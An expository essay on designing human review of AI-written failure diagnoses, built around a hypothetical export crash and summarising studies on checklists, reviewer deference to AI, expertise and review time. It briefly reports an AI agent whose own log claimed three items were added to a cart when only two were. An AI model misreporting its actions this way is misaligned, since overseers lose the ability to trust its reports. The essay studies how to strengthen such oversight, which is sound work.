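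Suppose the company installed a new version of the export program at 16:10 on Monday. The export of a 2.1-gigabyte file started at 02:00 on Tuesday. One step failed at 02:03, and the program repeated it more than 4,000 times while its memory use climbed. The first memory warning appeared at 02:41, and the export crashed at 02:44. A week earlier, the company had exported a 2.3-gigabyte file on the same server without trouble.

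The table shows a possible checklist and the answers of an engineer who looked up all the evidence. The last row adds the general question and the answer of a colleague who read the report and saw the memory warnings. The engineer can answer "Cannot tell" to any question on the checklist, but then has to note what is missing.

| Question | Evidence to consult | Answer that fails the report | Answer for the export report |
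|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the export fail in the way the report describes? | Last entries in the log | No | Yes, it crashed |
| 2. Was the stated cause present before the first sign of trouble? | Log from the start of the run | No | Yes, the file had its full size at 02:00 |
| 3. Has the export succeeded when the stated cause was present? | Logs from the past month | Yes | Yes, with a larger file a week earlier |
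| 4. Does the stated cause explain every unusual entry? | Full log of the run | No | No, it doesn't explain the repeated step |
| 5. Would the fix stop the failure from coming back? | Memory use during the run | No | No, the repeats would fill the extra memory too |
| 6. Does the report leave out a recent change that could have affected the export? | Record of software changes for the past day | Yes | Yes, the new version installed at 16:10 |
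| Do you agree with this report? | None specified | No | Yes |

The report passes the first two questions and fails the other four. The second question rules out any supposed cause that appears only after the trouble starts, but it doesn't expose the error here because the file was already large when the export began. The third is more useful here because the answer shows that file size alone can't explain the crash. A large file might still have contributed, for example if less memory was free that night, so the engineer shouldn't conclude that size is irrelevant.

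The fourth question lets the engineer fail the report without naming another cause. A colleague looking for the cause would know from the answers that the crash is not in dispute, and could start with the log at 02:03 and the new version of the program.

The checklist probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two verdicts, because the engineer who filled it in had read much more of the evidence than the colleague. After reading the full log, the engineer would probably have answered no to the general question too. The rubric studies show where the errors in AI-written diagnoses lie, but none of them compared reviewers who used separate questions with reviewers who didn't, so they aren't evidence that such questions improve review. Showing that would require experiments on whether checklists raise the catch rate.

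### Wording the questions

Each question should concern one claim and name evidence outside the report. In the Kubernetes study, raters checked whether evidence cited in the report supported its claims about the cause. The export report could do well on that question by citing only the memory warnings. In a real incident described by Senja and colleagues, their assistant correctly found that Kubernetes could not download a software image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, but the assistant had no access to the system where the deletion happened, and the engineers couldn't tell from its report that anything was missing. The sixth question on the checklist therefore requires a separate record of changes.

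Questions about omissions also need limits. A busy system may have dozens of changes in a day, and a report that listed them all would be useless. If the company doesn't restrict the question to changes that could have affected the export, almost every report will fail, including the correct ones.

The wording should also specify how precise the cause must be. "A problem with the backend service, API, or database" is vague enough to be partly true of many failures. A company could require the report to name a particular component and what went wrong with it. This would stop reports from passing just because they are too vague to contradict, though it would not expose a specific but wrong cause such as "the file was too large".

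A question about the fix can easily test the wrong quality. Senja and Porbeck both wanted to know whether the proposed steps were concrete. "Double the memory" is fairly concrete, and adding the server's name makes it completely so, but an engineer can carry out a concrete instruction perfectly without solving the problem. Asking whether the fix suits the stated cause would also let both mistakes through, because more memory would be a sensible remedy if the file really were too large. The fifth question therefore has the engineer compare the fix with the failure itself.

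A temporary measure may still be worth taking. In the file-upload incident, Google's engineers switched off attachments and reversed the change to the load balancer, but only the reversal dealt with the cause. Tian and colleagues' system gives separate recommendations for immediate relief, a permanent repair and prevention. The export engineer could approve extra memory for one night, if that would be enough for the export to finish, but reject it as the permanent fix. The form needs room for both decisions because approving the temporary measure may otherwise close the case.

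Offering "cannot tell" as an answer is not enough to make people use it. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, hardly anyone declined to answer once the AI's advice was on the screen. Asking what evidence is missing gives the engineer something definite to report, such as "the logs from last month have been deleted". The company should treat an unanswered question about the cause or the fix as unfinished work, because otherwise "cannot tell" has the same effect as approval.

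On this checklist, "yes" is the good answer to some questions and the bad answer to others. An engineer who says yes to everything out of habit will therefore fail even obviously sound reports on the third and sixth questions, and a manager can notice the pattern. But a hurried engineer may misread which answer is the bad one, so the form should print the bad answer beside each question.

Before using the checklist, the company can have two engineers apply it separately to some old reports and discuss where they differ, as Koutcheme and colleagues' raters did. If the engineers often disagree on a question, it may be unclear. Agreement is less informative, as the command with the wrong registry showed, so the trial should include failures whose real cause the company now knows.

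The number of questions also has to suit the time available. Nguyen Tung and colleagues' annotators took about three minutes per explanation to reach a single verdict, even though they could see the developer's repair. Six questions without an answer key will probably take longer. If the company has to shorten the list, it could drop the question about the symptom first, since models often get that part right by repeating information from their input.

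## Whether checklists and specific questions raise the catch rate

The checklist for the export failure is based on the assumption that engineers catch more wrong reports when they answer separate questions about the cause and the fix than when they are asked whether they agree with the report. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving reviewers the same AI-written text with different forms of question. An ideal test would also vary whether reviewers read the evidence before or after the report, since a question about the cause may help less once they have accepted the AI's explanation. For now, the case for specific questions rests on indirect evidence from studies that changed something similar, such as the instructions for a code review.

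### Security reviews with and without a checklist

In the nearest comparison, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review the same 160 lines of Java. The researchers had written the code, which registered new users of a web service, and planted two security flaws in it. When a database error occurred, the program copied the user's unencrypted password into a log file. It also used MD5, an outdated method of disguising passwords that attackers can break quickly.

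One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions adapted from a popular security guide, and the other's had 7 questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

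| Request to the reviewers | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 61 per cent, but 28 out of 41 is 68 per cent. It also describes developers who had instructions as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Developers without instructions found 12 per cent of the flaws, and the other three groups combined found 54 per cent, about four and a half times the share.

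Neither checklist significantly improved on the simple instruction to focus on security. But with about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is around 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Also, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end. If the checklists drove away less patient developers, those who remained in the checklist groups may have been more careful than those in the other groups.

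These results suggest that most of the improvement comes from naming the kind of fault, so asking "Is the stated cause correct?" might raise the catch rate nearly as much as asking six detailed questions. Naming the fault could help less with failure reports, though. Many developers without instructions had been thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code, and three said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. By contrast, an engineer asked "Do you agree with this report?" presumably already knows that the cause matters.

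Earlier experiments comparing checklists with unguided reading had mixed results, according to Braz and colleagues. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist detected more problems in code and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference in efficiency. Lanubile and Visaggio, and separately Porter and colleagues, found no significant difference in the number of defects people detected in software requirements. The requirements result deserves some weight here because requirements are usually prose, which makes them more like a failure report than code is.

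### Questions about an AI system's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the use of questions in reviewing AI-generated text in an online experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed five pieces of writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes. For each piece, GPT-4o had produced a six-step plan (four steps for the warm-up task) and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

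Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready the work was for use. One group then chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from multiple-choice options or in their own words. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

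Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance (accepting faulty outputs). The group asked these questions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but its rate differed significantly only from that of the what-if group. No group differed significantly from the control group, either in the share of faulty outputs accepted or in the share of correct ones rejected. These comparisons therefore show that one kind of question worked better than another, but not that either worked better than no question. Ratings of mental workload didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

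A second analysis, which adjusts for participants' backgrounds and the differences between tasks, appears to contradict the conclusion altogether.

| Questions about the plan | Participants | Order of accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | 33 |
| Both kinds | 59 | Second | 42 |
| None | 60 | Third | 52 |
| What if | 50 | Lowest | 58 |

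The adjusted order is the reverse of the original one. The order of the tasks is reversed too, with participants apparently more accurate on faulty outputs than on correct ones. The simplest explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts mistakes instead of correct judgements. In that case the assumptions group was right 67 per cent of the time and the control group 48 per cent, which would suggest that the questions helped. But the paper gives two very different p-values for this comparison, 0.002 and 0.33. The second is corrected for multiple comparisons, which couldn't account for so large a gap.

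Dropouts are another problem. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have been equal in size. But 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. About 15 more people must have dropped out of the assumptions group than the control group, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

Unlike the questions on the export checklist, these also had no right or wrong answers. They asked what the AI system had assumed, whereas the checklist has the engineer look up facts, such as those in last month's logs. Participants also saw the questions only after they had read everything and committed to a rating. Even so, in separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some participants back to steps and source documents they had skipped. One had skimmed a draft, unsure how to begin checking it, but noticed when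 asked about assumptions that the AI system seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

### Lists of requirements and highlighted errors

Other researchers have changed what reviewers see rather than the questions they answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser. The first study used the agent's standard display, a long record of its steps. People missed small errors with large consequences. For example, 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings on aquarium passes ended with a wrong result.

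In the second study, which compared three kinds of summary, participants found the most errors with a specification summary and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as a checklist might. In the final study, participants found errors faster with this screen, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. An engineer who has gone through a list may similarly feel that the report has been thoroughly checked.

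Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, report more encouraging results for a list of error types. They worked with three scientists to identify 20 kinds of error in AI answers to questions about scientific papers, including invented technical terms and false citations. Ten other scientists then evaluated answers about papers they had written. On their own, they noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. The list appeared to help them find subtler fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked.

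However, the study was qualitative and had no randomized control group. People might have found some of these errors by rereading the answer without the list, and the results don't show how many correct statements the list would lead people to question. People also need some expertise to apply the categories. For example, when an AI answer about tests of a microphone array left out the main early test, an expert recognised a mistake about the sequence of events, while a model developer noted only that the answer lacked detail.

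The strongest causal evidence for directing reviewers' attention within AI-written prose comes from an older field experiment, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* described in 2024. Researchers from MIT and the consulting company Accenture gave Accenture's business researchers ChatGPT text to use in two summaries of company profiles. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second marked possible errors in orange and listed omitted material in blue. The third added purple highlighting for statements that matched the prompt or other sources.

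People without highlighting missed 31 per cent more errors than the others on the first summary and 10 per cent more on the second. They noticed 17 per cent of the omissions, compared with 54 per cent among people who saw only errors and omissions marked and 48 per cent among those who saw all three colours. Using all three colours lengthened the work by 43 per cent on the first summary and 61 per cent on the second. The increase was not statistically significant when only errors and omissions were marked.

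The highlights gave participants far more help than a checklist question could, because the researchers had already used software and human judgement to locate many of the errors. In the export report, the equivalent would be an orange mark over "the file was too large". A company that could reliably produce such marks would have little need for the engineer to find the error. A less accurate tool might lead people to reject correct passages, as some reviewers apparently did when AI models flagged faults in video advertisements. MIT Sloan Management Review gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of participants.

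### Better judgement or more objections

A question can raise the catch rate simply by making people more suspicious of every report. Suppose a checklist raises the catch rate of the reviewer in the opening example from 40 to 60 per cent. Whether the reviewer's judgement has improved depends on how the false-alarm rate, which was 10 per cent, has changed.

The reviewer could raise the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent without getting better at spotting errors, by rejecting a random third of the reports they would otherwise have accepted. This would catch a third of the errors they used to miss, but it would also reject a third of the correct reports they used to accept, raising the false-alarm rate from 10 to 40 per cent.

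Most people would be less random and would start with the reports they already half doubted. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, describes this behaviour. It assumes that a reviewer feels some degree of doubt about each report and objects when the doubt exceeds a threshold. Doubt is higher on average for wrong reports than for correct ones, and in the simplest version both sets follow bell curves of the same width. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* below it, the distance between the centres of the two curves is

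*z*(0.40) − *z*(0.10) ≈ −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 standard deviations

This distance measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong reports from correct ones. If it stays the same and the reviewer lowers the threshold until the catch rate reaches 60 per cent, the false-alarm rate *f* has to satisfy

*z*(*f*) = *z*(0.60) − 1.03 ≈ −0.78, so *f* ≈ 0.22

A checklist that raised the catch rate to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 22 per cent would therefore have made the reviewer more willing to flag reports but no better at telling which ones contain errors. In the batch of 100 reports, it would catch two more errors and raise about 11 more false alarms. A company might still accept that trade if a missed error costs far more than a wasted check. If the catch rate rose as much but the false-alarm rate stayed near 10 per cent, the checklist would have improved the reviewer's judgement.

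Long lists can also raise false alarms because each question adds a chance of failing a correct report by mistake. Suppose that a report fails if it fails any one question, and that an engineer wrongly fails a correct report on each question 5 per cent of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a correct report fails a list of *k* questions is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 26 per cent for six questions and 68 per cent for 22. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster on the same confusing reports, which would make the rate lower. Still, engineers should perhaps take a second look before rejecting a report over a single failed question.

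Few of the experiments measured both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The security experiment measured whether developers found the two flaws, so we don't know how many harmless lines they objected to. Ghosh and colleagues measured both rates and found that the control group rejected correct outputs most often. The differences weren't significant, but they give no sign that the questions made people object to everything. Neither does Oladele and Adedayo's study, in which false alarms fell by half. Neither result is strong enough to show that a checklist for AI-written diagnoses would improve both rates.

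### Omissions, routine answers and steering

Ghosh and colleagues trace prompts of this kind to medicine and aviation, which have long used checklists. Success in those fields wouldn't show that checklists work for failure reports, because reminding a team to carry out a known step is easier than helping someone notice an unexpected fault. A list of known faults might even make reviewers less likely to notice others.

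The security experiment couldn't show whether the checklists or the instruction to focus on security made developers overlook other problems. Both checklists covered both planted flaws, and the researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code. The Accenture experiment came closer, because the researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, but the article doesn't include a separate figure for how many of those errors people found.

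*First Come First Served* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that provides some evidence against this worry. A comment pointing out one bug did not lead code reviewers to concentrate on similar bugs and overlook other kinds. But a comment is weaker than a checklist, because reviewers don't have to answer it and it doesn't give them an obvious place to stop. The fourth question on the export checklist, whether the stated cause explains every unusual entry in the log, offers some protection because it doesn't specify which fault to look for.

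Another objection is that people will tick the boxes without checking anything. In the security experiment, 54 per cent of the developers in each checklist group missed the password leak, even though their list contained a relevant item and the software warned them about unanswered questions. Routine ticking may explain some of these misses, but some developers may also have lacked the knowledge to answer the questions correctly. Among the developers who were told to focus on security but given no checklist, seven who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it.

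Braz and colleagues also excluded 15 people after checks that included whether they had skipped the whole checklist, so their results may overstate how well checklists work in ordinary use. In the experiment on AI plans, people had to answer a question about only one step and on average chose to consider several, but they were paid to take part and could earn a bonus for good feedback. An engineer who has answered the same six questions every morning for a year may be less curious, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

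A checklist can also steer reviewers towards the AI's mistake, especially if the AI system supplies the questions or helps answer them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some had only the document, some also had passages a search tool had selected from it, and others had an AI-written explanation. Both kinds of help made the work faster, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. The selected passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the complete document may be better for complex ones. A company that wants to save its engineers time would therefore be safer linking each question to the relevant part of the log than having the AI system draft an answer.

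An AI system's record of its own actions is also poor evidence for a checklist answer. One participant who supervised Magentic-UI believed a log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the browser showed that it had added only two. AI-written questions can mislead reviewers too. If the AI system attributed the export failure to file size, it might ask whether the server has enough memory for large files. The engineer could correctly answer no and never look for the retry loop. A fixed list written by the company's engineers is less likely to repeat the error in a particular report.

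Those engineers could check their form against the 12 questions in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021). The checklist is for people who design tasks for online workers, and is adapted from one for business decisions. One question asks whether workers might focus too much on a reference point, and another whether the task reveals other people's judgements. Draws and colleagues recommend using the checklist before collecting any data, when the design is still easy to change. They illustrate it with a case study and an analysis of published research, but neither tests whether reviewers catch more errors. A company using the checklist might notice that its form prints the AI's stated cause directly above the first question, and move it.

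## Choosing reviewers and giving them enough time

Two engineers using the same checklist can reach different verdicts because one knows the export program better or has more time to read the log. They may also react differently to learning that an AI system wrote the report.

### The same wrong grade under two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether teachers are less likely to correct a wrong grade if they think it came from an AI system. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's answers to an exercise and an initial grade of 5 out of 10. The survey randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

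It also decided at random whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. A list marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. They then gave their own grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade.

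| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh version | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient version | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted difference allows for the teachers' subject, county and background. The paper's main result is that harsh grades left a 22 per cent larger gap when teachers thought an AI had given them. That figure is the adjusted difference, 0.30, divided by 1.38. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14 per cent. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one for harsh grades. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed both together.

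These averages don't measure how many teachers caught the wrong score. A difference of 0.30 points could mean that one more teacher in ten left the 5 unchanged instead of correcting it fully, or that all the teachers corrected it slightly less.

Every teacher saw a first grade, so the experiment measures the effect of the label, not of seeing a grade. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average. Some of that gap may come from anchoring on the 5, and some from ordinary disagreement about what the answers deserved. The same researchers have since registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which one group grades without any AI input.

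It is also unclear why the label mattered. After grading, teachers rated the first grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect in the harsh version to the AI's perceived ability and responsibility. But teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, which does not easily explain why they would trust it more. Teachers may also have chosen ratings that justified the grade they had just given. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5), so general scepticism about AI did not prevent the effect.

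### Whether to name the source

A company could respond by not telling engineers who wrote a failure report. If the results carried over, this might remove the extra deference to AI, but most of the gap in the grading experiment also appeared under the colleague's name. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study were biased towards a parser's draft even without knowing its source. We also can't easily tell whether a report that blames file size is harsh or lenient, so we don't know which of the two grading results would apply.

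Hiding the source would also deprive engineers of useful information. An engineer who knows that an AI system wrote the report can look for its typical mistakes, such as giving the symptom as the cause. It therefore seems better to name the source and add its record on similar failures, for example that the stated cause was right in 31 of the last 50 memory failures. This advice rests more on judgement than on evidence, since nobody has yet run the test that Goulas and colleagues suggest, of whether such records change how willing people are to overrule an AI.

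### Age, education and confidence with technology

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was small and not significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. In the lenient version, the label had no significant effect in any group.

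The evidence is too weak to justify excluding young, highly educated technology enthusiasts from reviewing AI output. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't prove that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the intervals overlap. They also compared teachers on at least nine characteristics in each version. With 18 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference on average.

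They may not have planned these comparisons in advance. The study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), is partly hidden, but the public part describes 600 participants in two groups and doesn't mention subgroups or a division into harsh and lenient grades. The four results probably also overlap, since younger teachers may be more confident with technology.

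Even if the differences are real, they show how much more a group deferred to an AI than to a colleague, not who reviews best. Younger teachers could have been more affected by the label and still given fairer grades than older teachers under both labels. The correlation Beck and colleagues found between negative views of AI and fewer missed errors is more relevant to recruitment.

### Experience and expertise

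Experience in the task itself seems to help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions (per cent) | Correct with wrong suggestions (per cent) |
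|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a company that looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for the most experienced reviewers. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got over half of the mammograms wrong. The groups were small, and they reviewed images rather than text. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

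Doctors who reviewed AI-written prose missed most of the errors in it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
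- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four errors. Between 7 and 9 doctors (35 to 45 per cent) sent each faulty draft unedited. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with each error properly. So 4 to 8 doctors edited each faulty draft without fixing the error. A company that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these doctors as good reviewers.

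The doctors caught each error only 25 to 35 per cent of the time, and caught the misspelled drug name about as often as the child's emergency. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people caught most of the garbled figures but few of the broken rules. A reviewer who misses a wrong cause in a failure report could apparently miss a simple slip as well. Even so, in PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 per cent that they were safe to use.

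The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts, so it doesn't show how many of these errors the AI's text caused. A doctor who didn't know the current vaccination advice would have given the wrong advice even without a draft. But doctors writing their own replies wouldn't have overlooked the misspelled name, because it came from the draft.

Adding a second doctor would have helped, but not enough. If two of the 20 doctors had been chosen at random to review a draft separately, the chance of both missing an error that 13 doctors missed would have been 13/20 × 12/19, or 41 per cent. For an error that 15 missed, it would have been 55 per cent. For the export report, a second engineer is likely to add most if they know something the first doesn't, such as how the program handles a failed step.

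Experts' limited time is also best used on the parts of the text that need their expertise. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors and two automated checkers looked for errors in the same 100 messages. The doctors counted 54 errors of clinical reasoning, compared with 43 and 36 for the checkers, but 16 problems with communication and readability, compared with 37 and 32. The study had no independent answer key, so a higher count may include more false alarms. Still, a company could reasonably leave the report's style to software or a junior colleague and ask the engineer who knows the export program to judge the cause.

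### More time for doubtful cases

Even a good reviewer needs enough time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, suspected that people stick to an AI's answer partly because moving away from it takes effort. In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from information such as absences and past failures. The workers could also see an AI's prediction, and the researchers had told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate. For 8 of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction to see whether the workers would reject it.

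The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early. They rejected 48 per cent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. On the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. But each worker saw just two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the paper's interval implies that 15 more seconds raised disagreement by anything from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

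The second experiment tested a way to divide limited time. Rastogi and colleagues randomly assigned 479 people to five groups. The AI was now about 60 per cent accurate, although participants again believed the figure was 85 per cent. Its confidence was high for 20 of the 40 students and low for the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Group | Seconds per student | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure | Correct overall |
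|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Equal time | 18 | 36.4 | 61.5 |
| Time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 37.5 | 61.0 |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 43.8 | 61.9 |

There were only two possible answers, so for the groups that saw the AI's predictions, the third column shows the share of the AI's errors they caught. Giving people more time when the AI was unsure hardly changed this share (37.5 per cent compared with 36.4). When they could also see that the AI was unsure, they caught 43.8 per cent of its errors, a significant improvement over the other groups with AI. No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so seeing the confidence alone may account for the improvement.

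Rastogi and colleagues also prove that their way of dividing the time is the best, provided that extra time never lowers accuracy when the AI is unsure and never raises it when the AI is confident. The second condition is doubtful for failure reports, because a confident report can contain an error that only a full reading of the log would expose. In the experiment, about 30 per cent of the AI's confident predictions were wrong, so people had only 10 seconds each for about 6 of its 16 errors. Those errors were hard to catch even with more time, since people who had 25 seconds and no AI prediction judged only 29.8 per cent of the students involved correctly.

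### Anchoring or trust in a false claim

Collins argues that these experiments don't show anchoring. Participants had been told that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and the practice round had confirmed it, so they had good reason to follow its predictions. Rastogi and colleagues' own model helps to explain the objection. Leaving out beliefs held before the task, it can be written as

odds of the AI's answer = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

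A person who weighs everything correctly has α and β equal to 1, and anchoring means β is greater than 1. Suppose a student's record favours a fail by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is 85 per cent accurate, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 0.85/0.15, or about 1.9 to 1, and an unbiased person should follow the AI. If the AI is 60 per cent accurate, the odds are 1/3 × 0.60/0.40, or 0.5 to 1, and the same person should reject its prediction. The experiments measured how often people agreed with the AI, and agreement rises when people overestimate its accuracy, as it does when β increases.

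Collins is also right that the first experiment is weak evidence, since it rests on one barely significant test and has no preregistration or public data. Röseler and colleagues did not find stronger anchoring under a time limit, which is another reason not to rely on the experiment.

He also claims that whenever people followed fewer wrong predictions, they followed fewer right ones too. This seems partly true of the group that saw the AI's confidence. The AI was wrong about roughly a quarter of the students, and this group's rate of catching those errors was about 7 points higher than the average of the other groups with AI. That alone should have raised its overall accuracy by 1.8 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.7, so the group probably lost some of the gain on the other students.

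Despite this criticism, showing the prediction made people less accurate when the AI was wrong and unsure. With 25 seconds, they were right 61.8 per cent of the time without the prediction and 37.5 per cent with it. That comparison is randomized, and people miss the errors whether the cause is anchoring or misplaced trust. The cause does matter for the remedy, because if people were trusting a false figure, an accurate one should help. People did better when they could see that the AI was unsure, which fits misplaced trust better than a simple shortage of time.

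Collins suspects that people usually give AI advice too little weight. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But that can happen either because people reject good advice or because they accept bad advice, so the result doesn't show which mistake is more common.

### Dividing an engineer's morning

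AI-written reports may not free up the time needed to review them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies to patients didn't consistently save time in live use, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 patient conversations, reports that errors in the drafts can add to the work.

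Suppose an engineer has three hours to review 20 failure reports, or 9 minutes for each. If 5 reports are doubtful and the engineer spends 5 minutes on each of the other 15, that leaves 21 minutes for each doubtful one. The 5 minutes have to be long enough to open the log and check the stated cause, because otherwise the engineer has almost no chance of catching a confidently stated mistake.

The AI's confidence shouldn't be the only way to identify doubtful reports. In the export case, the AI system may report high confidence that the file was too large, but the new version installed ten hours before the crash is a good reason to give the report 21 minutes. The engineer should also know why the report has extra time, since extra time without an explanation had almost no effect in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment.

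Making evidence easier to find may help reviewers as much as giving them more time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If finding last month's logs takes 15 of the 21 minutes, the engineer has 6 left to work out why a larger file caused no trouble a week earlier.

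## Testing whether the review catches errors

Once a company has chosen its reviewers, a reading order and a set of questions, it can measure how many wrong reports get through by giving its engineers reports whose errors it already knows. It can't take this figure from published experiments, because they used other texts and other people.

### Five groups of reviewers

Suppose the company picks 30 old failures whose causes its engineers have since established. For each failure, it prepares one correct report and one that gives a wrong cause. Every engineer reviews one report per failure, 10 wrong and 20 correct, and the company varies which 10 are wrong from engineer to engineer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used similar pairs to test 12 language models as reviewers of code for computer chips. Every design appeared in a faulty and a correct version, so differences between designs could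 not explain why a model did better on the faulty versions than on the correct ones, or the reverse.

The company then assigns engineers at random to five groups.

| Group | What the engineer reads | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report, then log | Do you agree with this report? |
| 2 | Report, then log | The six-question checklist |
| 3 | Log, then report, after writing down a cause | Do you agree with this report? |
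| 4 | Log, then report, after writing down a cause | The six-question checklist |
| 5 (blind) | Log only | What caused the failure? |

Everyone gets the full log and the same time limit, because otherwise a group might do better just by reading more. Each engineer gets the reports in a different random order, and nobody reviews a failure they helped repair.

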